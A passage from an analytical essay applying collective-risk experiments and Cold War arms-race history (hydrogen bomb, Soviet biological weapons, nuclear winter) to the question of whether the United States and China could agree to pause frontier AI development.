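None of these games includes a disaster. Milinski and colleagues (2008) added one in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They gave students €40 each and put them in 30 groups of six. In each of ten rounds, each student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into their group's fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone in the group kept what they had left. If it fell short, they all risked losing their remaining money, with a probability of 90 percent in ten groups, 50 percent in another ten and 10 percent in the rest.

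If every student paid a fair share of €20, the group reached the target and each student kept the other €20. If nobody paid, each could expect to keep €4 at a 90 percent risk of disaster, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. So the groups were in an assurance game at 90 percent, but were better off paying nothing at 10 percent. Five of the ten groups reached the target at 90 percent, one at 50 percent and none at 10 percent. The students responded to the size of the risk, as the one-round models of AI predict, but half the groups failed even at 90 percent, when they knew the target.

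Those players could not talk to each other. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups in a similar game did better when players could share their feelings and expectations, even when the players came from different cultures. The messages kept cooperative players from giving up when their group fell behind, but they had no effect on committed free riders.

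Unequal players can also benefit from talking. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment in which the software made three members of each group pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing, which left half the group richer than the rest. Once everyone was free to choose, the rich players still paid much less than the poor ones. When players could make pledges, however, the rich could signal that they would make up the difference, and far more groups avoided disaster.

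### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Players in the collective-risk game knew how much they had to pay to be safe, but they knew only the odds of losing their money if they paid less. In other cases, nobody knows how much is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments separate uncertainty about the harm from uncertainty about the threshold for avoiding it. They are the closest laboratory test of how a shared danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

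Barrett and Dannenberg put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1.00 each, and give them to the group. Each donated chip paid every player in the group €0.05. If the group gave fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost about €15. The chips stood for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, but the instructions did not mention the climate.

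Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips. If the other nine players give 15 each, the tenth can prevent the disaster by giving 15 too, which costs €6 and saves €15. But if the others give nothing, the tenth player cannot reach the threshold alone, and even a cheap chip costs twice what it pays back. Each player therefore does best by matching the others, whether they give 15 chips each or nothing.

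Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to a player who stands to lose €15. Each chip also pays every player €0.05, so an expensive chip brings its buyer €0.20, far less than its €1.00 price. But it brings the ten players €2.00 in total. They would all gain if everyone bought their expensive chips, yet each would rather leave the buying to the others.

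The table shows a player's payoff in euros. Giving a full share represents pausing. A full share is 15 chips when the threshold is known and 20 when it is uncertain.

| Outcome for a player | Threshold of 150 | Threshold between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten give a full share (R) | 12.50 | 10.00 |
| The other nine do, and this player gives whatever pays best short of a full share (T) | 2.75 | 18.00 |
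| Nobody gives anything (P) | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| Only this player gives a full share (S) | −9.25 | −14.00 |

The first column is an assurance game and the second a prisoner's dilemma. The expected threshold and the loss are the same in both.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. In another version, the threshold was 150, but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. Players could still avoid the loss entirely if each contributed a full share. Even a player certain that the loss would be only €10 would have contributed, since cheating would have left that player with €7.75 instead of €12.50.

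The students behaved much as the theory predicts. Before choosing, each proposed a nonbinding target for the group and made a nonbinding pledge of chips. Groups avoided disaster in 8 of 10 cases when they knew both the threshold and the loss, and in all 10 when only the loss was uncertain. In both failures, a single player gave far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, disaster was inevitable for 16 of the 20 groups and at least 80 percent likely for the other four.

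Players mostly pledged honestly in the assurance game, where they knew the threshold, and mostly tactically in the prisoner's dilemma, where it was uncertain. Those with an uncertain threshold pledged slightly more than the others, about 16 chips each compared with 15, but gave only about half as much as the others. More than three-quarters of them gave less than they had pledged, while 98 percent of the players who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged. In a questionnaire afterwards, many of those facing an uncertain threshold said they had made their proposals to get others to contribute.

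When the threshold was uncertain, many players still gave their ten cheap chips, although a purely selfish player would have given none. These contributions were not enough to prevent the disaster. People seem to give more when there is an uncertain threshold than when harm only grows gradually, a comparison that Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) made separately.

### How precise must the warning be?

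An expensive chip is worth buying if it lowers the chance of disaster enough to justify its price. With a loss of €15, this holds only if the range of possible thresholds is at most 15.8 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this limit by comparing five ranges, all centred on 150.

| Possible threshold | Value to a player of a chip that costs €1.00 | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
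|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster. In the third row, where the range was only ten chips wider, disaster was certain for every group. The paper reports 500 students, but its results for the first and last rows are identical to those published in 2012, so the two papers appear to share 200 players.

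A group of ten makes free riding especially tempting, because each player bears only a tenth of the harm from holding back a chip, whereas two players would each bear half. With the same prices and an uncertain range that began where their cheap chips ran out, two players would face a prisoner's dilemma only if the range was between about 16 and 33 chips wide. They would be in an assurance game if it was narrower, and if it was wider, the expensive chips would not be worth buying even for the pair together. Having fewer players therefore reduces the set of cases in which they all want a deal that none of them would keep, but it doesn't make a selfish player any more willing to act on an imprecise warning.

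Groups in these two experiments chose only once. Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people at the University of Western Australia play ten rounds in groups of six, so players could see whether others were keeping their pledges. The threshold was either $120 or an unknown amount between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups facing the unknown amount received a surprise warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 or $108–132.

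On average, groups had a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster if they knew the threshold and a 42 percent chance if they never learned more about it. The chance was 38 percent after the imprecise warning and 61 percent after the precise one, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement after the precise warning could have been luck. The precise warning had a clearer effect on total contributions, which averaged $124, compared with $101 without any warning. Even then, most groups aimed for the middle of the range and accepted a large risk. They would have been completely safe if each member had paid $22 instead of $20, but only two of the ten groups contributed that much.

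Knowing the threshold helps less when staying on the safe side requires a larger contribution. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a larger online experiment with 750 people. Every group that knew it had to give half its money reached the target. When groups knew they had to give three-quarters, only 64 percent did, and when that same target was uncertain, 28 percent did. Some groups began with the lower target and learned halfway through that the danger was closer. They raised their contributions sharply, but only 28 to 36 percent reached the new target, depending on how precise the warning was. A late warning may leave too little time to make up for earlier complacency, even when people believe it.

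### The same problem in an AI race

Barrett and Dannenberg think their results apply to other dangerous thresholds, such as the point at which overuse of an antibiotic makes a disease resistant. For AI, the threshold could be the level of capability at which developers lose control. The one-round models treat building superintelligence as a single recognisable step with an uncertain outcome. If governments can see that step coming, their uncertainty is mostly about the impact of taking it, and uncertainty about impact did not undermine cooperation in the laboratory. But if dangerous AI arrives through many small improvements and nobody knows which one will be fatal, the threshold itself is uncertain.

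Climate damage depends on countries' combined emissions, while the danger from AI may depend mainly on the most advanced system. The mechanism can still work. Suppose two equally advanced states each decide whether to take one more step. Being a step ahead is worth 1, being a step behind −1, and being level 0. Disaster is worth −80 to each state. In one case, the threshold for disaster is equally likely to be at any of the next 100 steps, and in the other, at any of the next 20.

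| Outcome for a state | Threshold in the next 100 steps | Threshold in the next 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop (R) | 0 | 0 |
| It takes the step alone (T) | 0.2 | −3 |
| Both take the step (P) | −0.8 | −4 |
| Only its rival takes the step (S) | −1.8 | −5 |

In the first case, a step brings a 1 percent chance of disaster, an expected loss of 0.8. That is slightly less than the advantage of being ahead, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each step looks worth taking, although a hundred of them would lead to certain disaster and leave neither state ahead. In the second case, the chance is 5 percent and the expected loss is 4, so the states are in an assurance game. Each needs only 25 percent confidence that the other will stop.

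Each safe step through the first range leaves fewer possible locations for the disaster, so the next step is more dangerous. After 20 safe steps, the expected loss equals the advantage of being ahead, and from then on the game is an assurance game. But by then the states have already run a 20 percent risk of disaster and have come to expect each other to advance.

These numbers apply to a case where both governments know the range and consider every point in it equally likely. AI experts disagree about both the range and the odds within it. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that an uncertain threshold also reduces cooperation in experiments where players don't know the odds, which is closer to governments' situation.

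### Role-playing an AI race

In role-playing games about AI, players act as governments and companies and can invent their own moves. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 sessions of one such game, *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 participants, and at least 39 sessions included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so.

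Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and decide what research to fund without knowing the others' choices. They can keep some of these decisions secret. The research leads towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys such a system, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

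Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. The facilitator could then privately ask each team whether it would comply or cheat. Cheating was easier if the teams had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a large research capacity cheated. In other games, governments tried to negotiate in the last turns, when the technology was nearly ready, and mostly failed to agree on terms.

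No team delayed deployment because of an imminent danger, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew about the risks and had spent earlier turns, while playing company leaders, urging others to take safety seriously. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the side that was ahead to stop it from finishing. This fits the idealised race experiment mentioned earlier, in which participants who had fallen behind took more risks.

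A broken agreement does not show that the players were in a prisoner's dilemma, because a team might cheat either because it would rather win alone than share a pause or because it expects the other side to cheat. The facilitators asked only whether each team would comply. To tell the two motives apart, they would also have to ask what each team would do if it were certain that everyone else was complying.

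The game's design probably encourages racing too. Teams have formal conditions for victory, and the facilitators describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. A team that stops may lose its chance to win, and players face no real consequences if they destroy the simulated world. In the models' terms, players may therefore have a higher T than a real government would. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, so that participants would take that possibility seriously.

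The evidence consists mainly of the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game and wrote the paper. They filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they rarely say how often an outcome occurred. Most players came from Europe or the United States. Those playing the Chinese government were usually at least as careful about safety as those playing the American government, but this is evidence of how Western participants imagine China. The list of participating groups has no category for government officials.

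After running the games, the facilitators came to think that a state would often accept a rival's success only if it had a guarantee that it could keep its own system of government. An agreement might therefore need to include such a guarantee. It would make losing less frightening, so a state would need less confidence in its rival. But the facilitators doubt that anyone yet knows how to stop the winner from breaking the promise.

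*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 1,535 written scenarios about AI risks. On average, the models chose the action that was best for everyone in 47 percent of prisoner's dilemmas and 57 percent of stag hunts, but individual models varied widely. Claude 4.5 Opus chose that action in 98 percent of prisoner's dilemmas and 70 percent of stag hunts, while Gemini 3 Flash chose it in 18 percent and 85 percent. A government that asked an AI model for advice might therefore get a different answer depending on which model it asked.

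### From students to governments

The laboratory results are most useful where they test reasoning that would apply to any player with the same payoffs. A government deciding whether to give up a small, certain gain for a tiny reduction in danger faces the same calculation as a student with a €1.00 chip. The effect of an uncertain threshold is therefore more likely to apply to governments than the exact success rates, which already vary between student experiments. When the range of possible thresholds was very wide, almost no group escaped disaster in the one-round games, while groups in the ten-round game had a 42 percent chance of escaping it.

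Other features of the experiments make cooperation easier than it would be between states. Players knew exactly what everyone stood to lose, and in the repeated games they saw every contribution at the end of each round. Nobody could run a secret project. A player who trusted the others and was wrong lost a few euros, whereas a government might fear losing its independence. But governments have years to negotiate and can use inspectors and penalties, while most of these players could exchange only a few numbers. No experiment can show how people would behave if they believed a mistake might kill everyone.

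Governments also choose on behalf of others. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) had groups elect representatives to play a collective-risk game for them. The groups could vote them out afterwards. Voters tended to prefer selfish representatives, who contributed less than their share. The groups still did well because fairer representatives covered almost all of the shortfall. But in a pause between two states, neither can make up for the other's refusal to stop.

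## What Cold War rivals thought they were playing

Players in an experiment are told their payoffs, but historians have to infer a government's payoffs from what its leaders did, said and wrote. Most behaviour in an arms race fits more than one game. In the Cold War versions of these games, building weapons corresponds to racing, and mutual restraint to a joint pause.

| What a state does | What this suggests about its ranking | Games that fit |
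|---|---|---|
| Arms while its rival arms | P > S | Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game, deadlock |
| Refuses a deal it believes its rival would keep | P > R | Deadlock |
| Goes on arming although it believes its rival has stopped | T > R | Prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, chicken |
| Stops once it is convinced that its rival has stopped | R > T | Assurance game, harmony |
| Stops while its rival still arms | S > P | Harmony, chicken |

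For most of the Cold War, only the first row was easy to observe. The other four depend on what a government believed, and evidence of that usually stays secret for decades.

The rivals themselves seldom thought in terms of these games, which are mostly labels that scholars applied to the arms race from outside. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) calls it a myth that game theory shaped nuclear strategy. A 1971 survey of 177 nuclear strategists outside government found only two mathematicians. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, estimated that its reports might fill twenty feet of shelf, but that he could count the pages discussing game theory on one hand.

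### Which game fits an arms race?

The prisoner's dilemma came first. Zagare and Slantchev recount in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches* that scholars quickly saw it could explain why states pay for arms races that leave neither side safer. Glenn Snyder's *"Prisoner's Dilemma" and "Chicken" Models in International Politics* (1971) used it for arms races and used chicken for crises.

Jervis added the stag hunt in 1978. In this game a state has only defensive reasons to arm, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it also has an offensive reason, because it would gain by exploiting a rival that had disarmed. According to O'Neill, political scientists saw the importance of the stag hunt before game theorists did. Most game theorists had never heard of it or thought it trivial, because one of its equilibria is ideal for both players.

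In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) allowed different arms races to be different games. They combined each state's ranking of the outcomes with its rival's, so a state with a prisoner's dilemma ranking could face one with a stag hunt ranking. They rejected chicken, in which a determined state makes its rival give way, as too unstable to describe a long arms race. They also listed four things that can hide a rival's true ranking or conduct: deliberate misrepresentation, poor intelligence, misinterpretation, and a government's imperfect control over its own forces and officials.

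Deadlock was easy to overlook because it poses no puzzle. If even one state prefers an arms race to mutual restraint, no deal is possible, however much the other wants one. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) repeats a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that analysts who see a conflict should ask whether the two sides had any common interest before asking why they failed to act on it.

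### The same first choice on both sides

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1985) tried to measure the rankings directly. He used survey answers from members of the United States Senate and from "surrogate" Soviet political elites, who stood in for the Soviet leaders he could not survey. He also reviewed public declarations by both governments. He concluded that the two sides were in a "perceptual dilemma", in which each had a different and mistaken picture of the payoffs.

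| | As Americans saw it | As Soviets saw it | Actual ranking, according to Plous |
|---|---|---|---|
| American first choice | Both disarm | Only the United States is armed | Both disarm |
| Soviet first choice | Only the Soviet Union is armed | Both disarm | Both disarm |

In *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993), Plous again argued that the arms race was a perceptual dilemma, in which each side most prefers mutual reductions and least wants to disarm alone. These are the preferences of an assurance game, but each side arms because it thinks its rival has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma.

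The evidence is much weaker for the Soviet half of the table than for the American half. No member of the Soviet leadership answered the survey, and stand-ins can report only what they think Soviet leaders wanted. Public declarations don't reveal those preferences either, because a government that hoped to be the only armed power would also have praised disarmament. The American evidence is limited too, because a senator might not admit to wanting nuclear superiority most, and senators did not decide alone how many weapons to build.

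A second study offers a way to tell the two situations apart. Plous (1987) had subjects play either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma and varied how the other side behaved. When the other side kept to the status quo, competition continued in both games. When it took unilateral steps towards disarmament, subjects cooperated significantly more in the perceptual dilemma, where only a false belief prevented cooperation.

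Governments occasionally ran a similar test on each other. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev promised similar cuts eight days later. The 1991 exchange fits an assurance game, but the Soviet Union was falling apart by then, and Gorbachev had strong reasons of his own to bring those weapons home.

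Jervis describes how a false picture of a rival can persist. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and agreed that a country with no aggressive plans had no cause to fear it. An official who thinks this way will take a Soviet objection as proof of hostile intent. By the 1970s more Americans accepted that the Soviet Union might be afraid of them. A survey found that 36 percent of military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had been divided over whether Russia wanted to conquer the world or only to expand.

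Too much understanding of a rival can also be dangerous. In the 1930s many British leaders thought misplaced fear had helped to cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as having limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis judges that this policy would have suited a Germany content with the status quo, but instead helped to destroy Europe. A government that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game can end up with S, the outcome of cooperating while the other side defects.

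Rivals may also keep building weapons when both know that more are useless. O'Neill explored this possibility in a model of the superpowers' enormous arsenals. In the model, each side understands that nuclear superiority has no military value and knows that its rival understands this too. But each is unsure whether its rival believes that both sides understand it, and for some patterns of belief both keep building.

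### The hydrogen bomb and the missing Soviet half

The American debate in 1949 and 1950 over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb was largely about S, the payoff to a state that holds back while its rival goes ahead. Opponents of the programme thought the United States had so many atomic bombs that it would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Advocates disagreed, and Jervis quotes one of their warnings: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." President Truman sided with the advocates in January 1950.

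The best-known testimony from inside the Soviet project suggests that the Soviet Union would not have held back if the United States had. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a leading dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his circle would have seen American restraint either as a trick or as a sign of weakness or stupidity. Either way, he wrote, they would have pressed on, to avoid the trap or to exploit the mistake.

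A suspicious player in an assurance game wants to avoid a trap, while a player in a prisoner's dilemma wants to exploit a mistake. Sakharov did not say which motive would have prevailed, and Stalin may not have needed to decide. Sakharov's testimony is also one scientist's judgement of how politicians would have reacted to something that never happened.

### A deal the Americans did not want

On 10 May 1955, five years after Truman's decision, the Soviet delegation to a United Nations subcommittee proposed reducing conventional forces and prohibiting atomic weapons. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, finds that the two sides were by then near agreement on the main terms of a treaty, but no treaty followed.

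Evangelista concludes from declassified American documents that the United States did not want an agreement at the time, and that the game was therefore a deadlock rather than a failure of trust between two governments that both wanted a deal. He traces this to domestic pressures to arm and to the political coalitions behind each government's bargaining position. His argument counts against theories such as Plous's, which blame the arms race on leaders' misperceptions. A more trusting Eisenhower would still have had to deal with a Defense Department and military chiefs who had their own views on disarmament.

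The Soviet record for 1955 is thinner, so Evangelista had to rely partly on Nikita Khrushchev's taped reminiscences and the memoirs of a Soviet diplomat who defected. But the American documents are enough to establish a deadlock if they show that Washington preferred no treaty to the one on offer.

The sources became available very slowly. One important source is a memorandum that the secretary of defense sent Eisenhower in June 1955. Officials refused to release much of it in 1982, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in July 1989. Until then, outsiders could easily have taken the American position for caution about Soviet cheating, because a government that prefers an arms race and one that fears its rival will cheat will both object to a treaty.

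Evangelista and Plous may each be right about a different part of the Cold War. Preferences can change over thirty years, and a government can want one kind of agreement and reject another. Eisenhower's officials were considering sweeping disarmament, while Plous surveyed senators after two decades of narrower arms control treaties. Oye points out that a government may want to match its rival's restraint but struggle to do so, because arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling weapons.

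### A treaty the Soviet Union broke

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the case hardest to reconcile with the view that the superpowers mostly wanted mutual restraint. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it came into force in 1975. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections.

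Around the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union began a large secret expansion of its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that developed weapons from diseases such as plague, anthrax and smallpox. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

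The United States was not in an assurance game over biological weapons. It gave up its own while the Soviet Union still had a programme, which suggests that it preferred disarming alone (S) to both sides staying armed (P). American officials thought the weapons unreliable, had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and did not want to show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. They could tolerate being wrong about the Soviet Union. Jervis argues that a state that can survive being cheated need not react to every sign of danger.

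Soviet motives are harder to establish. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme like his own. In December 1991 he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet inspection team and found no such programme. He soon left his job and emigrated to the United States. American intelligence may have encouraged the Soviet belief. Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian and former American diplomat, has argued that the FBI used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme after Nixon had ended the real one.

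Several facts suggest that fear of American cheating was not the Soviet Union's main motive. If it was, the Soviet Union could have been a suspicious player in an assurance game. But it vastly enlarged its programme instead of just keeping a reserve in case the Americans cheated. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an American biological attack, whereas a secret germ arsenal could not deter anyone. Leading Soviet biologists also promoted the programme, partly because military money could rebuild their field. Soviet genetics had suffered badly under Trofim Lysenko, who rejected it and had Stalin's support.

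Alibek's account is good evidence of what one manager believed, but he joined Biopreparat after the expansion had begun and had no part in the original decision. Managers of a forbidden programme also had reason to tell their staff that the enemy was doing the same. The public record contains no full account of the Politburo's reasons, but the available evidence suggests that influential people in the Soviet armed forces and science wanted the weapons for their own sake, and that suspicion of the Americans made the programme easier to justify.

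Inspections might have helped under either motive, but Nixon's public renunciation and a signed treaty were not enough to stop the Soviet programme.

### Would the bomb ignite the air?

Few arms races have carried a risk that building or testing a weapon would destroy everyone, including its builders. The American atomic bomb project briefly faced that risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If each fusion released enough heat to set off others, the reaction could spread around the world.

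Teller's colleague Hans Bethe soon found that this was extremely unlikely. Such a fire spreads only if the burning region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They found that the losses exceeded the gains even with assumptions chosen to favour a disaster. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

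Arthur Compton, who directed the project's work on plutonium, recalled in 1956 that Teller's suggestion had made him think it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending the human race. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later rejected this account and said the calculations had ruled the disaster out.

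A limit of three in a million would be extremely strict. By Papenhausen's formula, even a state whose rival had already stopped would choose this limit only if it thought disaster was more than 300,000 times as bad as victory was good. Compton was also talking about stopping while Germany might continue, which places S above P. But if an American bomb could ignite the air, a German one could too, so stopping the American project would prevent disaster only if Germany failed to build a bomb or discovered the danger in time. Compton's position makes most sense if he thought a German bomb was far from certain.

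On the German side, Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was not pleased by the prospect of setting the planet alight. There is no good evidence that this fear slowed German work. The two sides never discussed the danger with each other, so the episode doesn't show whether rivals would stop together. It does suggest that some of the people building a weapon would have put avoiding a shared danger ahead of victory. The calculation favoured going on, so whether their government would have agreed was never tested.

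### Nuclear winter

In the 1980s a shared danger became a public subject in both countries. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues reported in *Science* that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause months of freezing temperatures over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Soviet scientists ran their own climate models and discussed the results with the Americans by satellite link.

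The nuclear winter theory changed the payoffs of using nuclear weapons more than those of owning them. Even if a superpower destroyed its rival's missiles in a surprise attack and suffered no retaliation, the smoke might ruin its own harvests. That risk lowers T for a first strike, much as the risk of losing control lowers T for a state that builds superintelligence alone. A government could believe the theory and still keep thousands of warheads it hoped never to fire, although Sagan argued for reducing the arsenals until they were too small to cause a nuclear winter.

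Both leaders knew of the research on nuclear winter. Ronald Reagan mentioned it in an interview with the *New York Times* in February 1985, comparing a nuclear exchange with the volcanic eruption that had caused a "year without a summer" in the nineteenth century. Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that American and Soviet models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. This is the strongest evidence of an effect on a Soviet leader, but he was speaking more than a decade later and explaining a policy he was proud of.

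There is much less evidence that the research changed decisions. In a 1985 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that a nuclear winter was possible but saw no need for a basic change in policy. It cited the danger as a further reason for deterrence and missile defence. Leon Gouré, who studied Soviet publications for the Pentagon, thought Moscow was using the theory largely as propaganda against American weapons. Each side could fit the finding into its existing policy. The scientific estimates also became less extreme, and by 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider thought a milder "nuclear autumn" was more likely.

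The superpowers agreed in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles, and their combined stockpiles fell steeply after 1986. No one has separated the effect of nuclear winter research on these cuts from the effects of other causes. The Soviet economy was struggling, the Chernobyl accident had shown Soviet leaders what radiation could do, and Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons since before the research appeared.

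An earlier attempt to change a rival's understanding of the payoffs was more deliberate. According to Oye, American negotiators at the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (1969–1972) tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction. By this logic, missile defences are dangerous because they make a first strike more tempting. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Soviet leaders may have accepted the American logic, or they may have wanted to stop an American technology they could not match.

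### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Cold War governments had decades to correct their mistakes. A state that misjudged its rival in 1955 could try again in 1963 or 1972. If a lead of months in AI proved decisive, a memorandum correcting such a mistake 34 years later would almost certainly come too late.

The ignition problem is a closer parallel to superintelligence than the arms race that followed, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its own builder. But the physicists knew which reaction they feared and could calculate whether it would spread. Any competent physicist in Moscow or Berlin could in principle have repeated the calculation. No one has a comparable equation for the probability that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, so two governments that look at the same evidence may reach very different estimates.

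Leaders also gave up little by believing in nuclear winter, because neither wanted a nuclear war anyway. A government that accepts the danger of superintelligence has to consider giving up medicines, economic growth and military power, and the companies that expect to profit will argue against doing so. In this respect, AI is more like the case of the Soviet biologists who lobbied for weapons research than that of the climate modellers.

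Other differences favour an AI pause. A germ weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant, so inspectors would have found it harder to get started at Biopreparat than at frontier AI's huge data centres. Inspectors of an AI pause would first need an agreed definition of what a paused state may do. Oye notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed a statement of principles for détente and then disagreed markedly about what would violate it.

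## What the United States and China say and do

Historians of the Cold War eventually read some of the memos in which officials set out what they wanted. The equivalent papers on AI are still secret, so outsiders have to rely on speeches, summit statements, plans, bills and chip sales. These reveal a good deal about what each government fears but very little about what it would do if the other stopped developing frontier AI.

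### What to look for

The games predict different behaviour when the subject is inspections, a rival's restraint or a government's own chance of a lead.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspections** | Wants to inspect its rival, but would gain by escaping inspection itself | Wants to inspect its rival, and wants its rival to see that it has stopped | Has no use for them, except as a demand that will block a deal |
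| **Its rival visibly stops** | Keeps racing | Stops too | Keeps racing |
| **A deal would cost it the chance of a lead** | Keeps the deal only if penalties make cheating unprofitable | Keeps the deal if it is confident that its rival will | Refuses even a deal that is certain to hold |

Evidence on the second row would settle most of the argument, but none exists. Neither government has stopped frontier development, so nobody has seen how the other would respond. The behavior in the other two rows is easier to observe but also easier to misinterpret. A government in an assurance game might refuse inspectors because they would see military secrets, and a government in a prisoner's dilemma might admit them as a condition of a deal that leaves it better off than a race would.

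### American speeches and American chips

The White House titled its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race* and compared the contest with the space race. The comparison leaves out the shared danger, since neither country's Moon rockets threatened the other. The plan did show some interest in verification, proposing to use location features on advanced chips to keep them out of rival countries. But this would let the United States check on its rivals without letting them check on it, and a government in any of the three games would want that.

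President Trump has come closer than the plan to describing T, the payoff from racing alone. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes him as saying of relations with China, "Whoever wins AI wins." At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he also said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management.

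Trump calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because he dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". American officials now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, including systems already on sale. Trump's remarks about super intelligence are therefore poor evidence of what he thinks about machines that far exceed human abilities, or of how likely he thinks people would be to lose control of them.

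Trump's opposition to global rules does not by itself show deadlock, because a government that only feared cheating would oppose them too. Worldwide regulation is also a different proposal from a verified pause by two countries, which nobody is publicly known to have offered him.

Chip sales are better evidence of what a government believes than speeches are, because selling chips to a rival means giving up some advantage. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an AI chip one generation behind its best, in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government convinced that a lead of a few months would decide everything would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help close the gap.

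American policy has since become stricter. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He also defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

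With the new restrictions, Washington gives up sales to slow China down, which shows that it values its lead in a race. The restrictions don't show whether it would trade that lead for a joint pause, because a state in an assurance game also wants to win a race it expects to happen. Bessent's reason is defensive, which fits an assurance game slightly better than Trump's slogan does.

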